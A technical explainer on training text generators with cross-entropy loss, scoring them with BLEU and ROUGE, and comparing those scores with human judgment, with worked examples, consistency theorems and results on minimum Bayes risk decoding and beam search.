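# From training loss to automatic metric to human judgment: what happens when BLEU and ROUGE are optimized directly

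## The training loss, the automatic metric and the human rating

Text generation programs write language, for example by translating a sentence, summarizing an article or captioning a photograph. Their developers work with three measures of success. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to lower a *surrogate loss*, a quantity that is easy to minimize and stands in for the score the developers want to improve. Afterwards, an *automatic metric* scores the outputs, usually by comparing each one with a *reference*, a text that a person wrote for the same input. When the developers can afford it, they also collect *human ratings*, which are scores or preferences that people give to the outputs. The best-known automatic metrics are BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries. Researchers have long treated a rise in these scores as progress, and some have trained systems to raise them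 directly. Whether this training produces better text depends on how closely the three measures agree.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) covers training loss, BLEU and human ratings for the same translation task. For English to French, Google's engineers trained a neural network on 36 million sentence pairs, maximizing the probability of the reference translations. Eight such networks working together reached a BLEU score of 40.35 out of 100 on a standard test set, against 37.0 for the best older system, which assembled its output from stored phrases. Human raters also rated the neural translations higher, giving them an average of 4.46 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.87 for the older system and 4.82 for translations by people.

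### Cross-entropy training

A translation model of this kind builds its output one word at a time (strictly, one word or piece of a word). Given a source sentence $x$, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary as the first word of the translation, then for every entry as the second word given the first, and so on. The probability of a whole translation $y$ is the product of these steps, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, write as

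$$P(y \mid x; \theta) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<n}$ for the words already in place.

Training goes through the reference translations word by word and adjusts $\theta$ to make each next word more probable. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the sum of $-\log P(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}; \theta)$ over every word in the references. Suppose a reference has three words and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1, so the loss on the sentence is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.30. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss per word. Here it is about 2.15, which corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between roughly two equally likely words.

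This loss is popular because it is a sum over words that varies smoothly with every parameter, so an optimizer can always compute which small change would lower it. But it doesn't include BLEU, as *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* points out, or any ranking of the wrong translations. On a given training pair, the loss depends only on the probability of the reference, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a near-perfect paraphrase or to gibberish. Shen and colleagues also point out that the model always continues a correct text in training, while in use it continues its own earlier words, including any mistakes.

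### BLEU on one sentence

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) dates from 2002, when its inventors wanted a substitute for slow and expensive human evaluation. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which describes a fast implementation for use during training, gives the standard formula:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words, and $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Usually $N = 4$ and each weight $w_n$ is 1/4, which makes the exponential the geometric mean of the four precisions. BLEU clips the counts, so an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, a candidate consisting of "the" eight times would have perfect one-word precision against any reference that contains "the".

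Precision alone would favor very short outputs, since a candidate with only a few words can score highly if those words are likely to appear in the reference. The brevity penalty BP corrects for this. It is 1 if the candidate's length $c$ is at least the reference's length $r$, and $\exp(1 - r/c)$ if the candidate is shorter.

Take the reference "the committee approved the new budget on friday evening", which has nine words, and four candidates:

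| Candidate | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the committee approved the new budget on friday | 8/8 | 7/7 | 6/6 | 5/5 | 88.2 |
| the committee passed the new budget on friday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 52.5 |
| the committee approved the new budget on monday | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 74.2 |
| the committee passed the new budget friday | 6/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0 |

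Every n-gram in the first candidate matches the reference, so it loses points only for length, and its score is the brevity penalty, $\exp(1 - 9/8)$, or 0.882. The second candidate replaces "approved" with "passed", which stops two bigrams, three trigrams and three of the five 4-grams from matching. The product of the four precisions falls to 1/8, whose fourth root is 0.595. Multiplying by the brevity penalty gives 0.525, so a harmless synonym lowers the score by 36 points on a 100-point scale.

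The third candidate makes a real error by naming the wrong day, but it loses only 14 points because "Monday" is the last word and so affects only one n-gram of each length. The fourth is ordinary newspaper English but scores zero. It shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its 4-gram precision is zero, which makes the geometric mean of the n-gram precisions zero too.

A second reference containing "passed" would restore the lost points, but many test sets have only one reference per sentence. In *Climbing Mount BLEU*, Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2016) count the harsh treatment of synonyms and the equal weighting of every word among BLEU's obvious problems, but they also note that BLEU has tracked human judgment very well in many cases. This may be because, over the thousands of sentences in a test set, unlucky synonyms lower competing systems' scores about equally.

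The formula also does not define a word. If one laboratory's software splits the full stop from "evening" and another's does not, the same translation gets two different scores. According to *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), differences in such settings often change the score by more than the gain a paper reports for its new method. To remedy this, the 2018 paper offers SacreBLEU, a program that fixes the settings and prints them next to the score.

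### ROUGE and the caption metrics

The case for automatic scoring of summaries was again one of cost. Lin, in *ROUGE*, puts even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a large summarization contest, at over 3,000 hours of human work. ROUGE-N divides the number of matching n-grams by the number of n-grams in the *reference*:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that the candidate matches}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}$$

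BLEU divides by the number of n-grams in the output, so it measures how much of the output appears in the reference. ROUGE-N measures how much of the reference appears in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. The "passed" sentence above scores 7/9 on ROUGE-1 and 5/8 on ROUGE-2.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the reference's length gives a recall $R$, dividing by the candidate's length gives a precision $P$, and the score is

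$$F = \frac{(1+\beta^2) R P}{R + \beta^2 P}.$$

At the Document Understanding Conference, $\beta$ was so large that only recall counted. Recall alone has the opposite weakness to precision, since a longer text covers more of the reference and so scores higher.

Lin shows the difference between the variants on the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" tie on ROUGE-2, because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L with $\beta = 1$ scores them 0.75 and 0.5. But ROUGE-L also gives 0.5 to both "the gunman police killed" and "the gunman kill police", while ROUGE-2 correctly scores the first higher.

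Two more metrics come from image captioning. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) averages a caption's n-gram similarity to many reference captions and gives little weight to phrases common across all images. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) parses the caption and the references into objects, attributes and relations and measures how much these overlap.

### Why the metric makes an awkward training target

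Ordinary training cannot optimize BLEU directly because it needs a gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when each parameter changes a little. BLEU is computed from a finished text, and a small parameter change either leaves that text the same or changes whole words. Suppose a model gives "approved" a probability of 0.51 and "passed" 0.49 as the third word, and the program outputs the more probable one. Raising 0.51 to 0.52 doesn't change the output, so BLEU stays at 88.2. Lowering it has no effect either until "passed" becomes more probable, and then BLEU drops to 52.5. The gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it doesn't show how to adjust the parameters. Shen and colleagues instead optimize the *expected* score over sampled translations, whose probabilities change smoothly with the parameters.

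A second difficulty is that BLEU is a score for a whole test set, and the score of the set is not the average of the scores of its sentences. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, show why with a simplified BLEU, in which sentence $i$ has $m_i$ matches among $w_i$ n-grams. Writing $w$ for the total number of n-grams,

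$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{w} \cdot \frac{m_i}{w_i} \qquad \text{but the plain average is} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{m_i}{w_i}.$$

The corpus score weights each sentence by its length. If one sentence has 10 matches out of 20 and another has 5 out of 5, the corpus score is 15/25, or 0.60, while the average of the two sentence scores is 0.75.

Real BLEU departs further from the average, because the geometric mean and the brevity penalty also apply to the totals. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) observes that one matching 4-gram anywhere in the corpus keeps the whole score above zero. The newspaper sentence in the table would therefore have a limited effect on the score of a large test set. A system can also exploit the pooled brevity penalty, as Smith and colleagues relay from earlier work, by writing long translations for the kind of text it handles well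 and short ones for the kind it handles badly. The total length comes out right and BLEU rises, although nobody would prefer the shortened translations.

Training on BLEU therefore requires a version that works on single sentences. Shen and colleagues smooth the counts so that a sentence with no matching 4-gram no longer scores zero. Google's engineers used their own score, GLEU, which is the smaller of n-gram precision and n-gram recall. Training "on BLEU" usually means training on a related score, which is one more substitution, though probably a minor one.

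### How people rate text

A human rating depends on the question raters are asked and the protocol they follow. Google's raters, who were fluent in both languages, compared translations of 500 sentences. They saw each source sentence with several translations side by side and scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). A 4 meant that most of the meaning was there, perhaps with some grammar mistakes, and a 2 meant that significant parts were missing. The engineers published some of the translations with their ratings and said they disagreed with a few of the ratings.

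Other protocols divide quality into separate questions. The organizers of a 2015 captioning contest on COCO, a large collection of photographs, gathered 255,000 judgments from online workers, and Anderson and colleagues later used those judgments to test SPICE. Two of the five questions were about overall quality: whether a caption was at least as good as a person's, and whether it could pass for one. The other three were about correctness, level of detail and similarity to a human description.

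Vedantam and colleagues had workers compare captions instead of rating them on a scale. They showed workers a reference caption and two candidates and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. They repeated this across dozens of references for the same image, with three workers each time. People find it easier to compare two sentences than to rate one from 1 to 5. However, this method measures similarity, and Vedantam and colleagues stress that the caption most like a typical human one is often not the one people like best.

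In error marking, annotators highlight each faulty stretch of a text and label the type and severity of the error. The score is a weighted count of these errors. Translation researchers widely use a scheme of this kind called Multidimensional Quality Metrics. Error marking is slower and takes more skill than rating on a scale, but it links the score to specific words.

The choice of protocol can bias the result. Judges at the Document Understanding Conference estimated how much of one human-written summary a system's summary covered. This is itself a judgment of overlap with a reference, so it probably made agreement with ROUGE more likely. Ratings also differ from the *intention*, which is what developers or users want the text to be or do, and five hundred scored sentences are only a sample of it.

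### Two gaps

The *surrogate gap* is the metric score lost because training minimized the surrogate loss instead of optimizing the metric. Let $M(\theta)$ be the expected metric score of the outputs of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the loss. The gap is then

$$\max_\theta M(\theta) - M(\hat\theta).$$

Nobody can compute the first term for a large network, but experiments show that the model with the lowest loss doesn't always have the best score. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer design behind most current language models, reports an example from English-to-German translation. The example involves label smoothing, which moves a tenth of the target probability off the reference word during training and spreads it over the vocabulary. With smoothing, perplexity on the development set, which rises with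 the loss, worsened from 4.67 to 4.92, but BLEU rose from 25.3 to 25.8. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found the same pattern, and that recalibrating the unsmoothed model's probabilities recovered only part of the difference in BLEU.

Label smoothing's half-point effect on BLEU is small, and elsewhere in the Transformer experiments the loss is a good guide to BLEU. A two-layer model had a perplexity of 6.11 and a BLEU of 23.7, while the largest model had 4.33 and 26.4. The method used to search for a high-scoring translation can affect BLEU more than label smoothing did. Google's engineers varied two search settings on one trained model, leaving its loss unchanged, and its English-to-French BLEU ranged from 27.2 to 31.4. Searching only for the most probable translation gave 30.3, which is below the best score partly because each added word lowers the probability, favoring outputs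 that are too short.

The *metric gap* is the difference between what an automatic metric rewards and what people judge to be good. The wrong day outscoring the right synonym is a small example. Anderson and colleagues give another, in which n-gram metrics treat captions of a girl on a tennis court and a giraffe in a field as similar because both contain "standing on top of a". Two other captions have no words in common, although they describe the same pan of chopped vegetables. The gap also appears when whole systems are scored. Further training of Google's system toward GLEU raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. With 500 sentences, that difference in ratings is not evidence of either harm or improvement.

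Mathematicians can prove results about the surrogate gap that they can't prove about the metric gap. Cross-entropy and BLEU are both formulas, so a mathematician can prove whether optimizing one also optimizes the other (a property known as consistency) for every possible distribution of texts. The metric gap is between a formula and human judgment, and nobody has written down a function that computes how good people would find a translation. If somebody had, developers would use it as the metric. Researchers can instead collect ratings and check how well a metric tracks them, but the result holds for the kinds of systems and texts they sampled, and a system trained to raise the metric may produce texts of a different kind.

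## What can be proved about the step from loss to metric

The link between a surrogate loss and its target is easiest to analyze when there are only two possible outputs. For example, a spam filter computes a score $f(x)$ for each message $x$ and predicts $+1$ (spam) if the score is positive and $-1$ (not spam) otherwise. Its developers want a low error rate, but the error rate, like BLEU, provides no useful gradient, so they train on a surrogate loss $\phi(yf(x))$, where $y$ is the correct label. The product $yf(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and $\phi$ is large when the product is very negative. Two common choices are the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - yf(x))$, and the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-yf(x)})$, which is cross-entropy for two labels.

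Some errors are unavoidable, because the same words can appear in spam and in genuine mail. The useful quantity is therefore the excess, meaning how far a loss lies above the lowest value that any function could reach. Let $R(f)$ be the error rate, with minimum $R^*$, and let $R_\phi(f)$ be the average surrogate loss, with minimum $R_\phi^*$. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that

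$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \le R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*$$

for every function $f$ and every distribution of messages and labels. The function $\psi$ depends only on the surrogate loss. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, so a filter whose hinge loss is within 0.02 of the minimum also has an error rate within 0.02 of the minimum.

For convex losses they give the formula $\psi(\theta) = \phi(0) - H\big(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\big)$, where $H(\eta)$ is the lowest expected surrogate loss on a message that is spam with probability $\eta$. With the logistic loss, $H(\eta)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\eta$, and the formula gives $\psi(\theta) \ge \theta^2/2$. Rearranging,

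$$R(f) - R^* \le \sqrt{2\big(R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*\big)}.$$

This guarantee is much weaker. An excess logistic loss of 0.02 permits an excess error of 0.2, and an excess that large can occur. Suppose a message is spam with probability 0.6, and the filter estimates just under 0.5. It predicts "not spam" and is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%, although its logistic loss is only $0.693 - 0.673 = 0.020$ above the minimum. The guarantee improves if few messages have a spam probability close to 0.5.

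The proof works one message at a time. If a message is spam with probability $\eta$, the wrong prediction raises the expected error by $|2\eta - 1|$ and, by the definition of $\psi$, raises the expected surrogate loss by at least $\psi(|2\eta - 1|)$. Because $\psi$ is convex, averaging over messages gives the inequality.

Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex loss is consistent only if it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero. Their counterexample, $e^{-2\alpha}$ for $\alpha \le 0$ and $e^{-\alpha}$ for $\alpha > 0$, has a kink at zero. For any message whose probability of being spam lies between 1/3 and 2/3, a score of exactly 0 minimizes this loss. Even a perfectly trained filter would therefore give the same score to a message with a 40% chance of being spam and one with a 60% chance.

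### Exponentially many outputs

A translation program chooses among far more than two outputs. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) points out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. Wrong outputs also differ in how wrong they are, so the target is now a loss $L(\hat y, y)$ for producing $\hat y$ when the reference is $y$. This loss could be one minus sentence-level BLEU.

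Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, study a program that gives each of $k$ possible outputs a score and produces the one with the highest score. Let $q$ be the distribution of correct outputs for one input and $f$ the program's vector of scores. Write $\delta\ell(f,q)$ for the excess target loss and $\delta\phi(f,q)$ for the excess surrogate loss on that input. The calibration function is

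$$H(\varepsilon) = \inf_{f,\,q}\ \delta\phi(f,q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta\ell(f,q) \ge \varepsilon.$$

The calibration function $H(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest excess surrogate loss a model can have while its target loss is at least $\varepsilon$ worse than the best possible. If $H(\varepsilon)$ is zero for some positive $\varepsilon$, a model can get arbitrarily close to the minimum surrogate loss and still be at least $\varepsilon$ worse than the best on the target loss. Consistency therefore requires $H(\varepsilon) > 0$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

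Their Theorem 2 extends this from one input to the average over all inputs. Let $\check H$ be any convex, non-decreasing function that never exceeds $H$. Then

$$R_\Phi(f) < R_\Phi^* + \check H(\varepsilon) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_L(f) < R_L^* + \varepsilon.$$

Training the surrogate loss to within $\check H(\varepsilon)$ of its minimum guarantees that the target loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its own minimum. A large $H(\varepsilon)$ helps because training can then be less precise.

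To obtain exact values, Osokin and colleagues analyze a quadratic surrogate, $\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{c}(f_c + L(c,y))^2$, which pushes each output's score toward minus its loss. They apply it to sequences of $T$ yes/no labels, of which there are $k = 2^T$. The 0-1 loss counts a sequence as wrong if any label is wrong, while the Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong. The calibration functions are

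$$H_{\text{0-1}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4k}, \qquad H_{\text{Hamming}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8T}.$$

For 20 labels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee for the 0-1 loss requires the surrogate loss to come within about $2.4 \times 10^{-9}$ of its minimum, while the guarantee for the Hamming loss requires only $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. For 100 labels, the requirements are about $2 \times 10^{-33}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, so the 0-1 guarantee still holds, but nobody could train precisely enough to use it.

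The factor $1/k$ comes from a worst case in which two sequences have probabilities $\frac12 + \frac\varepsilon2$ and $\frac12 - \frac\varepsilon2$, and all others have probability zero. Moving each of the two scores by $\varepsilon/2$ is enough to make the model predict the wrong sequence, but the surrogate loss averages over all $k$ scores, so it rises by only $\frac{1}{2k} \cdot 2 \cdot (\varepsilon/2)^2 = \varepsilon^2/4k$. For the Hamming loss, Osokin and colleagues define a sequence's score as the sum of scores for its separate labels. An error in one label's score then shifts the scores of a huge number of sequences, and the surrogate loss rises noticeably. Without that restriction on the scores, even the Hamming loss has a calibration function between $\varepsilon^2/4k$ and $\varepsilon^2/2k$.

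The number of training examples that guarantees an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\check H(\varepsilon)^2$, and so to $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving the permitted error multiplies this number by 16. It also grows exponentially with $T$ for the 0-1 loss, but only polynomially for the Hamming loss.

Partial credit probably helps in text generation too, since a metric that required an exact match with the reference would be the 0-1 loss. But the favorable formula doesn't carry over to BLEU or ROUGE, because neither is a sum over positions. Text generators also train on cross-entropy, not on a quadratic loss.

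Several popular surrogates are not consistent. The structured support vector machine extends the hinge loss to sequences. According to *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020), the basic multi-class version of this loss is consistent for exact matches only if every input has an output with probability above 1/2. Few sentences meet this condition in translation, because more than half of all translators would have to write the same translation.

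Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, object that researchers usually stop once they have shown a loss to be inconsistent, although such losses often work well. An inconsistent loss's calibration function may be zero only for small $\varepsilon$. In one example from the 2017 paper, it is zero up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but for large enough errors above that threshold it can be exponentially larger than the consistent alternative's. Developers who can accept the remaining error would reach it with far less training.

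### The same model under two decoding rules

Cross-entropy has an advantage over these losses, which is that minimizing it recovers a whole probability distribution. Let $P$ be the distribution of translations that people would write for a given source sentence, and $Q$ the model's distribution. The expected cross-entropy is

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\big(-\ln Q(y)\big) = \sum_y P(y)\,\big(-\ln P(y)\big) + \sum_y P(y) \ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

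The first sum on the right is the entropy of $P$, which training can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$, which is never negative and is zero only when $Q = P$. So the excess cross-entropy is this divergence, and a model that reached the minimum would give every translation the same probability that people write it.

This holds for the word-by-word loss of a translation model because each word's probability depends on the words before it, so the product of these probabilities is a distribution over whole sentences. Some other language systems score the parts of an output separately. Corro (2023) proved in *On the inconsistency of separable losses for structured prediction* that common losses of this kind, used to find names in text or parse sentences, can fail to recover even the most probable output.

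Even with the right distribution, the program still has to output one sentence. Suppose there are three possible translations, where A expresses one reading of an ambiguous source sentence and B and C are two wordings of the other reading:

| Output | Probability | Score against A | Score against B | Score against C | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
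| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.58 |

Suppose a model correctly assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to A, B and C being the human reference translation. A is the most probable output, but B has a higher expected score because it scores 0.1 against A, 1 against itself and 0.8 against C. Its expected score is $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.58$, compared with 0.46 for A. A program that outputs the most probable translation therefore scores 0.12 less than it could, and further training on cross-entropy would not help because the model is already perfect. If the metric were exact match, A would be the right choice, with an expected score of 0.4 compared with 0.3 for B.

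Consistency therefore depends on the loss, the metric and the decoding rule together. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the output with the highest expected score under the model's distribution. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019), in *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*, make the same point about conditional random fields, an older family of sequence models also trained on log-probability. These models are generally not calibrated to any particular loss when the program outputs the most probable sequence, but with minimum Bayes risk decoding they are calibrated to any loss that decomposes in the same way as the model. The same trained model can then serve several metrics, with the output chosen separately for each.

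With less favorable numbers, the most probable output can have an expected score near zero. Suppose output A has a probability of 0.001 and scores 0 against every other output, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over 9,990 paraphrases that score 0.9 against one another. A is ten times as probable as any paraphrase, but its expected score is 0.001, while each paraphrase's is about 0.9. *On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry* (2026) studies the same problem in programs that identify molecules, and proves that choosing each bit of an answer separately can be arbitrarily bad for scores that compare whole vectors.

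### From excess cross-entropy to lost score

No real model reaches the minimum, so it matters how much score a given excess cross-entropy can cost. Let $u(y, y')$ be a sentence metric between 0 and 1. Define $U_P(y) = \sum_{y'} P(y')\,u(y,y')$, the expected score of output $y$ against human references, and define $U_Q(y)$ in the same way from the model's distribution. The best output $y^*$ maximizes $U_P$, while minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the output $\hat y$ that maximizes $U_Q$. The regret is the expected score lost by producing $\hat y$ instead of $y^*$:

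$$U_P(y^*) - U_P(\hat y) = \big[U_P(y^*) - U_Q(y^*)\big] + \big[U_Q(y^*) - U_Q(\hat y)\big] + \big[U_Q(\hat y) - U_P(\hat y)\big].$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no output has a higher $U_Q$ than $\hat y$. Each of the outer brackets compares two averages of the same scores, one weighted by $P$ and the other by $Q$. As the scores lie between 0 and 1, the averages differ by at most the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac12 \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$, which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn $Q$ into $P$. The regret is therefore at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, states that $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$. Together these give

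$$U_P(y^*) - U_P(\hat y) \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

So the regret is at most the square root of twice the excess cross-entropy, measured in nats (natural-log units). The same bound holds when both quantities are averaged over many source sentences, because the square root is concave. The bound has the same form as the one for the logistic loss, and it also follows from the general theorem of Nowak-Vila and colleagues.

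The bound fully proves consistency, since the regret goes to zero when the excess does. But it is nearly useless as a guarantee for actual systems, because the excess is for a whole sentence and adds up over the words. At 0.1 nats per word, a 25-word sentence has an excess of 2.5 nats, and the bound is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. This gives no information, because the regret can't exceed 1. For a sentence of this length, the excess has to be under 0.02 nats per word to bring the bound below 1, and under 0.000002 to guarantee a loss of at most one point on a 100-point scale.

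Nobody can measure the excess, because the entropy of human translation is unknown, but the difference in cross-entropy between two models is a lower limit on the excess of the worse one. In the Transformer experiment, label smoothing raised BLEU but also increased cross-entropy by 0.05 nats per word piece. Over 25 word pieces, the smoothed model's excess is therefore at least 1.3 nats, and the bound is at least 1.6.

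This weakness comes mainly from cross-entropy itself, not from Pinsker's inequality. For example, a source sentence might have one correct translation, to which the model gives a probability of 0.49. The model gives the other 0.51 to an unrelated sentence that scores 0 against the correct one. The excess cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.49$, or 0.71 nats, which is less than 0.03 nats per word for a 25-word translation. But minimum Bayes risk decoding outputs the unrelated sentence, so the regret is 1, the maximum. Real models seldom concentrate their errors this way, but cross-entropy alone can't rule it out.

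### Guarantees with a limited number of samples

The derivation also assumes that the program can compute $U_Q$ for every possible sentence. In practice, it samples $n$ translations from the model and uses them both as candidates and as stand-ins for references, keeping the one with the highest average score against the others. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, bound the regret of this procedure. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

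$$\text{regret} \le 3\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{36}{n}\sqrt{d \ln d} + 2\,\mathrm{WD}(P, Q).$$

The first two terms come from sampling and shrink as $n$ grows. The theorem applies to metrics that represent each text as a vector of $d$ numbers and score two texts by the inner product of their vectors. Ichihara and colleagues give BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's vectors, as an example. The theorem does not cover COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings.

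The last term is the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest possible total when $Q$ is turned into $P$ by moving probability between sentences, with each amount moved weighted by how differently the metric scores the two sentences. This improves on the Pinsker argument. If the model prefers a paraphrase that the metric scores almost the same as the human wording, total variation counts the whole difference in probability, while the Wasserstein distance barely increases. But computing it would mean going through all possible sentences.

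The sampling terms are large at practical sizes. For a common vector length of $d = 768$, with $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 samples, they add up to 2.7. With 10,000 samples they add up to 0.31, but that requires comparing about 100 million pairs for each source sentence. The proof also requires the best output to be among the candidates, which a random sample doesn't ensure. So the theorem supports the observation that more samples help, with diminishing returns, but a developer can't use it to decide how many to draw.

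Ichihara and colleagues get a bound without the Wasserstein distance by replacing the model with one that repeats human outputs from a training set $D$. The distance term then becomes a multiple of $1/\sqrt{|D|}$. They regard this as an informal worst case, since real models generalize. However, the analysis keeps the input fixed, so $D$ would have to contain thousands of human translations of the same sentence, while most sentences in a training set have only one. A model with that many translations of one sentence might well be better than a real model.

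They also compare their result with a similar bound for choosing the most probable output, and find that the bound for minimum Bayes risk decoding is smaller once $n$ is large enough. This is weak evidence for the method, because a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller regret, and one regret is measured in metric score while the other is measured in probability. The example with A, B and C is a better argument.

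If a program decodes with a flawed metric instead of the true one, the bound also includes a term proportional to the metric's error. More samples or training examples do not reduce this term.

### Empty translations

Most translation programs have looked for the most probable translation rather than use minimum Bayes risk decoding. They usually use beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the best few partial ones at each step, so it can miss the most probable translation.

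Stahlberg and Byrne found out how often this happens by writing a search that never misses. Because additional words only lower a translation's probability, once a partial translation is less probable than some complete translation already found, the program can discard it and everything that could follow from it. Starting from the beam search result, this removes enough possibilities to make an exact search feasible. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with a Transformer that translates into German:

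| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Most probable translation missed | Empty outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best word at each step | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 kept | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 word pieces. With a larger Transformer it was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences, and with an older recurrent network for 47.7%. Beam search works because it usually misses the most probable output. Keeping 100 partial translations instead of 10 made the search ten times slower and found that output only slightly more often, while BLEU fell because the translations became too short.

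Some arithmetic shows how a reasonably good model can end up like this. Suppose it gives every word of an excellent 25-word translation a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of $0.7^{25}$, or about 0.00013. If the model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.0002, the empty translation is more probable. Yet moving that much probability to an output nobody would write raises cross-entropy by only about 0.0002 nats per sentence, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to remove it. Minimum Bayes risk decoding would hardly be affected either, since the empty translation scores zero against nearly everything else. By the Pinsker bound, an excess of 0.0002 nats can lower its expected score by at most 0.02. No such bound exists for the most probable output, which can change from an excellent translation to an empty one.

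Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model for what they call a massive failure to account for adequacy, or whether a translation conveys the content of its source. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) attribute the problem to the decoding rule instead. They found that samples from translation models reproduce various statistics of human translations well, while beam search output departs from them. The most probable translations together hold so little probability that they consider it essentially arbitrary which one ranks first. An approximate form of minimum Bayes risk decoding gave competitive results with the same kind of model.

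The second explanation seems closer to the truth. The model is wrong to prefer an empty translation, but the error can be tiny when measured by its training loss. Stahlberg and Byrne report a test that points this way. They forced exact search to produce translations of the reference's length, which was feasible for 48.3% of sentences. On those sentences BLEU was 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. The model apparently ranks translations of equal length sensibly but makes mistakes when it compares short ones with long ones. Dividing the log-probability by the length, a common remedy, brought exact search to 36.4, still below beam search.

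### Limited data and limited models

For the surrogate gap to vanish, search must be exact, the test sentences must come from the same distribution as the training sentences, there must be enough training sentences, and some setting of the model's parameters must reproduce the true distribution.

All the bounds above concern averages over one distribution. Translation contests break this condition, since much of their training text comes from parliamentary proceedings and web pages, while the test sentences come from news articles. A low average excess on parliamentary debates puts no limit on the excess for sports reports.

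For the amount of data, there is an encouraging theorem about sentence length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyzes programs that learn to imitate an expert step by step, which includes language models that learn to predict the next word. If the true distribution is among the $|\Pi|$ distributions that the model can represent, then after training on $n$ examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

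$$D_H^2(\hat P, P) \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\hat P$ is the trained model's distribution over whole sequences, and $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The sequence length doesn't appear, so errors need not accumulate from word to word. Since total variation is at most a constant times the Hellinger distance, the regret of minimum Bayes risk decoding also shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for sequences of any length.

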